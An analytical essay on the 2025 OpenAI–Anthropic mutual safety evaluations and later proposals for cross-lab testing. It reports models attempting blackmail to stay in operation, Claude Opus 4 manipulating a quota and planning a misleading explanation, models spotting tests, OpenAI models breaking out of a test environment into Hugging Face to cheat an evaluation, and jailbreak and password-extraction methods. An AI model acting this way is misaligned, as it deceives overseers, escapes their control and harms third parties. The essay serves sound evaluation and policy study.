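# The OpenAI–Anthropic safety tests of August 2025 as a precedent for cooperation between AI developers

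## What OpenAI and Anthropic did, and what they said should follow

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that build large AI models and compete for the same customers. In June and July 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on models that the other had already released to the public, and on 27 August 2025 both published their findings. OpenAI (2025) called this a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". Developers routinely test their own models and sometimes invite outside testers, but here two competitors agreed to look for faults in each other's products and publish the results. The exercise therefore drew attention as a possible precedent for safety cooperation between competitors.

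Most of the tests were alignment evaluations, which check whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users, for instance by deceiving them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a technical report by Souly, Kirk and colleagues from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as assessing whether advanced systems "reliably follow intended goals". These evaluations measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do in the test situation, rather than ability. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but hardly ever do so. Testers therefore build a fictional situation in which the model could gain by lying, put the model through it many times and count the lies.

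### The tests and the access

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that then powered ChatGPT. Both o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two Claude models can do the same when the user turns that mode on. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it was not compatible with Anthropic's testing software.

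OpenAI ran four groups of tests. One tested whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's standing instructions take priority over whatever a user types. For example, OpenAI hid a password in the standing instructions and then tried a series of tricks to get the model to reveal it. To test jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help, OpenAI took 60 requests that its policies prohibit and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, such as by translating it or rewording it in the past tense. To test hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, it asked the models questions about people and events without giving them web search.

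The remaining group of tests dealt with scheming, in which OpenAI included lying, deliberate underperformance and gaming the goal of a task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had designed 13 simulated work settings, and OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each setting. In one, the model can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. Using the tool would then lead to a much better outcome, and the testers check whether the model keeps its promise.

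Anthropic published its own report on its *Alignment Science Blog*. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, it had looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with human misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing and oversight. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unsigned summary of the report, describes the methods, which relied much more on automation than OpenAI's. Agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, many of them long and set in unusual circumstances. An investigator agent also carried out 50 open-ended audits of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic also used scenarios its researchers had built by hand, in which a model could choose to blackmail someone, leak documents or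 deny a person medical care.

Each company gave the other fairly modest access. OpenAI ran all its Claude tests over a public API, which let its software send requests to the models and receive answers over the internet but gave no view of their internal workings. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that block requests or answers, because otherwise a tester cannot easily tell whether good behavior comes from the model or from the safeguards. Anthropic had designed some of its tests around prefill, a feature that lets the tester write the opening words of the model's answer, but OpenAI's API did not offer prefill to outsiders. Both companies tested only models that customers were already using, so no finding could have delayed a launch.

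### Findings and limits

Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model and judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions. It was more critical of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which gave simulated users detailed help with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. Every model showed some sycophancy and would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when given a strong motive and a clear opportunity. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did very well on the instruction hierarchy, and both matched o3's perfect score on the password test, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The two companies' models differed most on hallucination. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and so got more right and more wrong. OpenAI saw almost no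 difference in scheming between the two companies' models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, before either report came out, and newer models have since superseded all six that were tested.

Both companies qualified these results, and their caveats matter for the exercise as a precedent because they show what this kind of testing could deliver. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring propensities, "the kinds of concerning behaviors models might attempt", and was not estimating real-world likelihoods. If a model lies in 10 of 100 runs of a scenario built to make lying attractive, that doesn't show how often it lies in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's researchers want the field to go further. In a passage that eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes, they wrote that developers need to know "how often, and in what circumstances" systems might attempt seriously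 harmful actions. The exercise could provide some evidence about the circumstances but very little about the frequency. Anthropic acknowledged this when it described its scenarios as artificial and unlikely to map closely onto real use.

OpenAI also disclaimed any exact like-for-like comparison and warned readers against "sweeping claims". This was more than ordinary caution, since the reasons are specific and some of them are large:

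- OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, adjusting them until they exposed faults in those models. For the tests of conflicting instructions, people had hunted for conversations that tripped up particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the same conversations to Claude. A good Claude score may partly reflect that nobody had gone looking for Claude's own weak spots.
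- An automatic grader scored the main jailbreaking test. When OpenAI's staff read through a large selection of the errors by hand, they concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading mistakes. The grader tended to mark a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success, and Claude redirected more.
- OpenAI's GPT models accept an extra layer of developer instructions that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left that layer out. On a test in which the model must tutor a student without giving away the answer, restoring it lifted GPT-4.1 above 0.75 and o3 above 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1.
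- Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the transcripts, which could introduce a bias. It also ran most tests through text-based software that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, and this may have held back OpenAI's reasoning models.

Some distortions favoured the company doing the testing, and others worked against it. Scenarios aimed at OpenAI's models probably made Claude look better, while the grader penalised it. This is some evidence against the suspicion that each company rigged its half, as is the fact that each published results in which its rival came out ahead. But the distortions still make it hard to rank the models. OpenAI also used its report to promote GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on sycophancy and hallucination. Anthropic did not test GPT-5 in its half, so the joint results cannot be used to check that claim.

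Standardising the tests would not stop models from suspecting that they are being tested. In some of OpenAI's scheming runs, reasoning models wrote that they suspected a test. In one run, o3 concluded that an impossible coding task was "likely a honeypot". A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and the UK AI Security Institute has since called this a key issue for alignment evaluations generally.

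### What each company wanted next

OpenAI's summary ends with two paragraphs on the future. In the first, OpenAI wrote that the tests had been "overall straightforward to run", but that more general scaffolding and more standardisation would make later rounds easier. Evaluation scaffolding is the software that runs a test on a model and records and grades the answers, and most of the defects listed above were in this software. A shared grader and an agreed way of handling each company's instruction format would have made the two halves of the exercise much easier to compare.

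OpenAI added that independent evaluators were particularly valuable for work on common tools and standards, and it named two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI. It did not propose that these bodies take over the testing or that developers be obliged to give them access.

OpenAI hoped that the exercise "illustrates a valuable path to evaluate safety at an industry level", and it wrote that AI labs must continue to hold each other accountable. It did not say who would organise industry-wide evaluations, which models they would cover, or what should happen when one developer finds something alarming in another's model.

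Anthropic's researchers called alignment evaluation "new and far from mature", as quoted by eWeek. PYMNTS reported that the company wanted the exercise to help the field mature and to "establish production-ready best practices". Anthropic justified involving a rival by saying that no single team can cover all the test ideas worth trying, an explanation VentureBeat quoted. The exercise partly supports this argument, since OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic's tests of its models covered areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing and a category called "Spirituality & Gratitude".

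For the next step, though, Anthropic stressed the public release of test materials, according to the summary of its report, so that a wider community could assess models without a coordinated partnership between developers. If every pair of developers needs its own agreement, five developers need ten of them, whereas anyone with API access can run a published test on any model on the market. But developers can train their models on scenarios they have seen, and publishing a test does not get a company to switch off its outer safeguards for the tester. A bilateral agreement can do that, and this was the main advantage the OpenAI–Anthropic agreement gave the testers over ordinary customers.

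Two people involved went further in interviews that the technology news site TechCrunch published on the same day as the reports. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, connected the exercise to the larger question of how the industry can set a standard for safety and collaboration while its members compete for investment, staff and users. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted to keep giving OpenAI's safety researchers access to Claude and to make such testing more regular. Both hoped that later rounds would cover more subjects and newer models, and that other developers would follow.

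In its report, OpenAI made firm commitments only about its own work. It said it would keep working on sycophancy and planned to publish more research on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation "in the near future". On cross-lab evaluation, in which one developer tests another's models with that developer's consent, OpenAI expressed hopes and said what was critical for the field, without promising anything. It referred to "future iterations" as if there would be some, but set no date and named no models or further participants. Zaremba and Carlini also expressed wishes and did not announce an agreement.

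Anthropic's preference for public materials led to action soonest, perhaps because Anthropic needed nobody else's consent. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. It released a second tool, Bloom, in December and an expanded Petri with 70 new scenarios in January 2026. A second round of tests between the two companies depended on both of them, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported only in September 2026 that they had come close to a formal arrangement.

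## How journalists, researchers and policy observers responded

Most of the coverage appeared within a week of the two reports, and journalists wrote most of it. Few outside experts published signed assessments. The most substantial came from two market analysts, a newsletter writer and a legal researcher, and only the legal researcher proposed next steps.

### The press

Several outlets treated the exercise as a precedent, or at least as a welcome rarity. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, published on the same day as the reports, called it "a rare moment of collaboration between rivals". Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies were looking for problems their own tests may have missed. ZDNET's *OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each others' models* (2025) made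 the largest claim, presenting the exercise as an answer to the worry that companies release models without proper testing and concluding that it showed how competing developers can work together. ZDNET conceded that the individual findings might not "make big waves", so the partnership itself was the news. PYMNTS quoted OpenAI's claim that nobody had done this before.

Other coverage treated the tests as a contest. ZDNET asked in its headline which models "came out on top". Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* found "stark philosophical and technical differences" between the two companies and organized the results around them, reporting that Claude dominated at following instructions but struggled with jailbreaks.

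The results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Technology Magazine noted that the automatic grader may have penalised Claude's more nuanced refusals. On scheming, OpenAI found the lowest rates in its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse. Each company had one of the better models and one of the weaker ones, so a customer worried about scheming would have learned little from knowing who made a model. eWeek called the results mixed, which fits the evidence better than a ranking does.

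The two companies' models performed differently on the hallucination tests, but journalists and commentators disagreed about what the difference meant. According to Technology Magazine, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #131 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, looked instead at how often a model was right when it answered, and found that Claude did much better. He expected to prefer o3 when an answer was trivial to check, and a model that often declines to answer when checking was not easy. That seems the right way to read the figures, and it means neither company did better overall on hallucination.

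A third group of articles turned the exercise into advice for business customers. VentureBeat said the companies believed that cross-testing would help businesses choose models. It closed by advising firms to test models with and without reasoning, compare several suppliers, and keep auditing a model after deployment. It also advised firms testing for misuse and sycophancy to score how useful a refusal is as well as whether the model refuses. *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025), published by the trade digest ETCentric, pointed readers to the same tips on 2 September.

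This advice is sensible, but most of it would have been so even without the tests. VentureBeat also described the goal as finding out how often models deviate from alignment, which the tests could not show. A buyer who took the scores as failure rates for a customer-service chatbot, for example, would have misread them badly.

### The dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude

Engadget found the joint assessment "intriguing" because Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms of service, context that most of the celebratory coverage lacked. Crouse (2025) reported in TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic announced the ban on 1 August, after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to test GPT-5. Engadget described the allegation slightly differently, saying that OpenAI's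 programmers had used Claude while building new GPT models.

Developers commonly run a rival's model to see how their own compares, whereas using a rival's programming assistant to help build a competing product is ordinary commercial use. Crouse reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's API access allowed for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic stressed that OpenAI's own technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. The companies disagreed about what OpenAI's engineers had been doing, but neither objected to safety testing as such.

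The dates also suggest that the two companies kept the ban separate from their safety work. Anthropic imposed the ban after the summer's tests, and both companies still published their results. Carlini also said after the ban that he wanted to keep giving OpenAI's safety researchers access to Claude.

Still, the episode exposed a weakness in the arrangement as a model. OpenAI had tested Claude through the public API, which Anthropic then closed to OpenAI. A company that relies on a competitor's ordinary terms of service can lose access over a commercial dispute unrelated to safety. A standing agreement could reduce that risk by giving named safety staff separate access, with its own rules on how they may use the results.

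### Analysts, researchers and policy observers

ZDNET got comments from two analysts at firms that advise businesses on technology. Chirag Dekate of Gartner called the collaboration "a strategic necessity" and took it as a sign that, for these companies, the shared risk of more powerful products now outweighs the immediate rewards of unchecked competition. The exercise is weak evidence for that claim, because testing models already on sale required little of each company, and the quarrel over Claude Code suggests that they were still competing hard.

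Dekate's other comment was more suspicious and better founded. He described the reports as "a sophisticated attempt to frame the safety debate on the industry's own terms", with the companies in effect asking to lead because they understand the flaws best. The companies did choose the subjects, run the tests and write the reports, but each also published results that favoured its rival, which would be unusual for a public relations campaign.

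Arnal Dayaratna of IDC thought the tests would lead the field to look beyond the quality of answers to how models respond to manipulation and whether their safeguards hold under pressure. He also called collaboration between suppliers crucial, because "shared testing frameworks and aligned safety definitions" give a consistent standard for responsible deployment. The August 2025 exercise had no shared framework, so his argument is a better case for a more standardised follow-up than for the exercise itself.

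Mowshowitz, who follows alignment research closely, was friendly but brief. He called the exercise "a cool idea", reproduced some charts and quoted a summary of the results by Sam Bowman of Anthropic. His one criticism of the measurements was that the sycophancy scores "suggest we're not doing a great job identifying sycophancy". He did not elaborate, but outsiders could compare the scores with an incident from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

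Felstead (2025), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, discussed the exercise in a November policy paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He argued that competing developers may all neglect safety even though all would gain by cooperating. He thinks an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum can handle general principles and some information sharing, but that direct dealings between developers allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise, and give each developer a stake in the others' safety.

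Felstead lists seven forms that cooperation between AI developers could take, from reporting incidents to one another and pooling computing power to jointly pausing development. He cites the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise as an example of safety testing between developers, which he defines as the "joint development and execution of standardised AI evaluations". The exercise fits that definition only loosely, because the companies neither developed the tests together nor standardised them. Felstead's own reservation is that the companies tested only publicly released models. He hopes that changes to American competition policy will allow deeper cooperation.

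### Objections to the design

Both companies had said that they tested only released models, though they presented this as the scope of the work and not as a defect. By the time they published the results, both had launched newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.1. In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic said that its long simulated conversations were likely to catch behaviour that ordinary pre-deployment testing with real users tends to miss. Such tests can therefore still reveal something new about a model already on sale, and the developer can use the findings in its next model. ZDNET reported that Anthropic's updates had already dealt with some of the problems OpenAI found.

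Another dispute from the same week shows how much timing mattered to critics. On 29 August a campaign group released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests. Google disclosed that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after release. Mowshowitz, who covered both stories, thought it plausible that Google had broken its pledges. The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise also came too late to help customers who were already using the models, although neither company had offered it as a check before release.

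The objection that each company chose its own tests has a better answer, because neither company chose the tests its rival ran on its models. This was much of the point of the exercise. According to ZDNET, developers do most alignment evaluation internally and publish it late or incompletely, and Anthropic wanted to address this. OpenAI wrote that the exercise had let it see its models in new scenarios and re-examine some of its own internal evaluations. But if both companies chose to leave a subject out, nobody else could add it. Anthropic partly conceded this, acknowledging that its assessments were still evolving and might not cover some areas.

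No outside party checked the results. Apollo Research had helped OpenAI design the scheming scenarios but did not verify the scores. The companies' rivalry provided some protection, since each had good reason to dispute a finding that treated its models unfairly. It protects less well against errors that favor both companies or that neither notices.

Outside checking would have been most useful where AI models did the grading. Both companies had conceded that this was a weakness, though their staff also reviewed some results by hand. Mowshowitz's newsletter carried a separate warning about AI graders from Christoph Heilig, who had tried 53 variations of a text on several models and reported that they scored pure nonsense 1.6 to 2.0 points higher than coherent writing. GPT-5's odd metaphors had prompted the experiment, and two other commentators, one of them at OpenAI, disputed that those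 metaphors were nonsense. Heilig was testing literary judgement, so his result applies only indirectly to safety grading, but it suggests that agreement among AI graders is a poor substitute for an independent check.

The companies conceded most fully that tests built around one developer's models may not transfer to another's. Technology Magazine's account of the transcripts illustrates the problem. When o3 planned to mislead someone, it typically wrote this plan in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4 avoided the language of lying even when it misbehaved in similar ways. In one run, after manipulating a quota, it planned to "carefully craft an explanation" that would draw attention to a separate quota system without directly admitting what it had done. A grader used to o3's frank admissions could easily miss similar misbehavior by Opus 4.

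Anthropic's tests had a related problem. On SHADE-Arena, which measures a model's ability to carry out subtle sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this to Claude's greater general skill at carrying out tasks on its own. If that is right, the score reflects ability as much as propensity for sabotage, and the limits of Anthropic's software could have widened the gap. The best reply is that developers discover such defects by running their tests on unfamiliar models, as OpenAI did with its jailbreaking grader.

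## Attempts to repeat the exercise and to bring in other developers

Wojciech Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini had hoped for further rounds with newer models and more companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a formal version of their 2025 tests. Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wanted the leading American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release.

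### The 2026 draft agreement

On 21 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a deal. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier in the year the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Each company would get API access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data during the tests.

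These terms would have changed the testing very little, since the 2025 tests also covered only released models. Their legal force could have mattered more, because a contract could have kept the safety testers' access open during a commercial dispute like the one over Claude Code.

The promise about data is harder to assess. It would have reassured a company that feared a rival might train on its model's answers, but testers need records. OpenAI found its jailbreaking grader's mistakes in 2025 because staff went back and read the answers, and nobody can recheck a published score once the tester has deleted the transcripts. A workable contract would probably have let each side keep its test records to check results and barred any other use of them.

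According to The Information, the talks took place before that summer's run of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. In the best known, which OpenAI disclosed in July, two of its models broke out of an isolated testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. OpenAI said the models did this to cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The draft therefore wasn't a reaction to the breach, and it might not have done much to prevent one, because a model can cause this kind of trouble during its developer's own testing, before it goes on sale, and the draft gave the other company no access at that stage.

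It is unclear why the companies did not conclude the agreement. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that they reached the formal contracting stage and that the deal was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan took those words from coverage summarised on a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, so the claim is at least second-hand. The heading of the Chinese summary implies that the talks were still going on. Ehsan also suggests that lawyers balked at exposing trade secrets and creating legal liability. That is plausible, but it is speculation, since the same article describes the reasons as unknown.

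Hostility between the companies does not fully explain the difficulty of repeating the tests, because they cooperated on other matters in 2026. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from American models in breach of the terms of service. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, called the two companies "arch enemies" but described an alliance between them as the Trump administration prepared its framework for regulating and evaluating AI. Copying and regulation threaten both companies, and they can respond to these threats without showing each other their weak points, which mutual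 testing requires them to do.

By September, OpenAI was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said this had been going on for several weeks. The phrase "steps to address safety issues" could cover mutual testing or, equally, something much looser.

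### Musk's proposal

Musk set out his plan in an interview published by The Economist on 23 July 2026. He wanted the leading developers to hold a call about safety and security every few weeks, and to give each other a week or two of early access to new models. With that access, he said, "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem the developer was not addressing, because Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Musk recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

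Musk repeated the idea on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and by then the breach had become central to his argument. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the companies he had in mind: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese developers. His main point was that a company shouldn't grade its "own homework". A partial Chinese transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* includes his comparison with proofreading, in which authors gradually stop seeing their own mistakes. He also worried that developers tune models to benchmarks, so that a model learns to pass the test without becoming safer.

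Reports differ on whose tests the companies would use. Abdullahi described a shared set of safety evaluations, or "test harness". In the transcript, Musk wants each company to run its own harness on the others' models. The results of the 2025 exercise were hard to compare, a serious weakness that a common set would reduce. Separate sets are better for finding what a developer has overlooked. They also fit Musk's worry about tuning, since a developer can't easily train for tests it has not seen. Musk also suggested that companies publish their testing tools, which would reduce that advantage.

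Developers would have little time to test each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before the July interview. At that pace, each of the four would have to test at least three rival models a month, with a week or two for each, even without Meta or any Chinese company taking part. The 2025 exercise took most of a summer. Much of the testing can now run automatically, so two weeks may be enough to catch glaring faults, but people would have much less time to read transcripts and argue about the grading.

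Musk pointed to American film ratings, which the industry set up to ward off government censorship, as proof that self-regulation can work. It's an odd example for his purpose, because film studios leave ratings to a common body instead of rating each other's films. The closest proposal to such a body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who on 14 July had called for a "Frontier AI Standards Body" to test models before release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it.

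### How other developers responded

The clearest endorsement came from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Ehsan took the quotation from other coverage, and the praise does not commit Microsoft to anything. Microsoft also has a large financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ehsan put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter.

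Other industry leaders proposed different remedies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced models and for third-party evaluation, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported stronger safety measures. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told the same summit that safety is primarily an engineering problem and that the industry should focus on building the technology safely, not simply on slowing down. Musk had reposted Amodei's essay and commented that Amodei was right, but he later explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan.

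Musk was also poorly placed to organise this. He and Altman had been fighting in court and online over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, though he said they could put that aside. At the summit he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning that AI might destroy humanity while courting investors. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, the Forum's members don't share unreleased models with one another, so Musk was asking for more than they already did. But xAI could begin without anyone's agreement by offering rivals early access to its next model.

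Including Chinese developers makes Musk's plan more useful but harder to carry out. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached roughly the level of the best American models, and its developer published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A company that sells access over an API can add a filter or withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so review before release would be especially valuable for such models. Yet the American companies were already cooperating to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, and Musk's plan would give some of those competitors early access. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought a sweeping AI deal unlikely at the coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Musk answered that companies could start at once without waiting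 for governments.

The draft agreement was close to the 2025 exercise in most respects, while Musk's proposal departed from both on the stage of access and the number of companies:

| | August 2025 exercise | 2026 draft agreement | Musk's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers |
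| Models | Two Claude models and four OpenAI models | Models already on sale | New models |
| Stage of access | After release, with some safeguards relaxed | After release, over an API | Before release, over an API, for a week or two |
| Data terms | Not reported | Neither company keeps the other's data | Logs to reveal copying |
| Publication | Each company published its findings | Not reported | Rivals raise the alarm if they see concerns |
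| Legal force | Voluntary | Legally binding | Voluntary, with government as a last resort |

### Distillation and trade secrets

Ehsan calls distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, "the quiet obstacle" to mutual testing, because anyone who can query a model can collect its answers. But when a model is already on sale, a tester gains little that a paying customer lacks. OpenAI's scheming tests in 2025 consisted of 1,300 runs per model, and its main jailbreaking test used roughly 1,200 requests. Anthropic's open-ended audits totaled about 5,000 conversational turns per model. A company trying to copy a model's general abilities would want far more material, on ordinary subjects such as programming and mathematics.

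The testers' only real advantage in 2025 was relaxed safeguards, which are more useful for finding a model's weaknesses than for copying its strengths through distillation. The 2026 draft also excluded unreleased models and barred each side from keeping data, so concern about distillation is a poor explanation for its failure.

A better objection to Musk's plan is that a rival with two weeks of early access could start copying the model before its release. Musk replied that attempts at distillation should be easy to see in the test logs. He is probably right about large-scale copying, which takes a great many requests, and the developer could also cap the number. Logs are much less useful against a rival that runs only legitimate tests, because nothing in them would look wrong. That rival could still learn what the new model can do, then bring forward its own launch or change its prices.

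This is the more serious worry, and it applies to some extent to released models too. Ehsan describes privileged testing as handing a competitor a map of a model's capabilities, guardrails and failures. The company bears the commercial cost at once, while everyone shares the safety benefit. Disclosure also worries OpenAI and Anthropic when the tester is not a competitor. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. In 2025 they had let a direct rival publish, but about models that would soon be out of date.

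### Liability after a warning

A rival might test a model and warn its developer in writing that the model will help build a weapon. If the developer releases it anyway and someone is hurt, the warning is evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". The risk of liability would give a competitor's warning some force even without a regulator, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to turn the testers away. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary schemes unstable, because only companies that join acquire a paper trail.

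The argument is valid but limited, because developers' own tests already create paper trails. Anthropic's published findings on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 2025 were also, in effect, a rival's documented warning about models in use, a risk OpenAI had accepted. A rival's warning may carry more weight with a jury than an internal memo, but the difference is one of degree. A company that refused an offer of testing may also have to explain the refusal after an accident.

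The size of the risk is uncertain because the law is unsettled. Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a disaster. Because the two companies disagree about who should pay for such harm, they will find it hard to agree in a contract on what a warning means.

Developers also have some reason to discount a rival's warning, even a justified one, because the rival can gain by delaying their launch. This hardly mattered in 2025, when no launch depended on the results, but it would matter a great deal under Musk's plan. The companies would then need a way to settle disputes quickly, perhaps by asking an independent tester to rerun the test.

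Ehsan proposes a rule that binds every developer, so that nobody gains by staying out. Such a rule would deal with the paper-trail problem, but smaller developers would find the fixed costs of testing harder to absorb. Ehsan was writing for investors and thought Microsoft would be well placed to profit.

### Competition law

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as Musk's AI business is now known) under the Sherman Act, the main federal law restricting agreements between rivals that limit competition. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The complaint quotes Amodei's view that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, which is official permission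 to cooperate without breaking competition law. It also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The lawsuit is about an alleged slowdown, not mutual testing. An agreement between competitors to release products later temporarily reduces customers' choice, while testing products already on the market and publishing the faults informs customers without reducing their choice. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's products this way in 2025, and the 2026 draft would have let them do it again, so competition law looks like a weak reason for abandoning the draft.

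Musk's version is riskier because companies would learn about each other's unreleased products, including roughly when they were due. If a developer postponed a launch after hearing from its competitors, a lawyer could present that as an agreement to delay, even if everyone had acted out of concern for safety. The companies could reduce this risk by having testers report only safety findings, keeping them away from staff who plan products, and leaving each developer to decide alone whether to release. Felstead's hope for changes to American competition policy makes more sense for this deeper cooperation than for a repeat of the 2025 exercise.

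Ehsan raises a different competition problem, which would exist even if every test were lawful. If two dominant developers certify each other's models, customers may come to expect a certificate that newcomers cannot easily get and that may do little to improve safety. The 2025 exercise avoided this problem because neither company certified anything. Publishing the tests, as Anthropic preferred, would also help newcomers.

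## Common standards, government institutes and independent evaluators

Many of the obstacles to mutual testing arise because the tester competes with the company it is testing. A neutral tester has no product launch of its own to move up, and if it ran the same tests on every developer's models, governments and customers could compare the results. In 2025, OpenAI recommended work on common tools and standards. Since then, developers have made more progress on giving outside evaluators access than on agreeing what those evaluators should measure.

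### What developers would have to share

To find out whose model lies more often, two developers need to use the same scenarios, and neither can have tuned them to its own model's weaknesses, as OpenAI did in 2025. They need the same scaffolding, since a model may fail a task just because the software presents its tools in an unfamiliar format. They also need enough runs, because if one model lies in 10 of 100 runs and the other in 16, the gap could easily be chance.

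Model settings are harder to agree on. The developers have to decide whether reasoning is switched on, what standing instructions the model receives and which safeguards stay active. Identical settings isolate the model, but they can put one developer at a disadvantage. In 2025, leaving out OpenAI's extra layer of instructions lowered some of its models' scores. If each developer instead sets up its model as it would for customers, the tests show how the product behaves. Either choice is defensible if the developers make it before they see the results.

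Using the same grader for every model isn't enough to make a comparison fair either. OpenAI's jailbreaking grader scored both companies' models in 2025 and still distorted the results. If two models each fail 2% of the time, and a grader wrongly fails 5% of one model's good answers but only 1% of the other's, the reported failure rates would be about 7% and 3%, although the models are equally safe. To catch this, people have to read a sample of each model's answers and publish the grader's error rate for each model.

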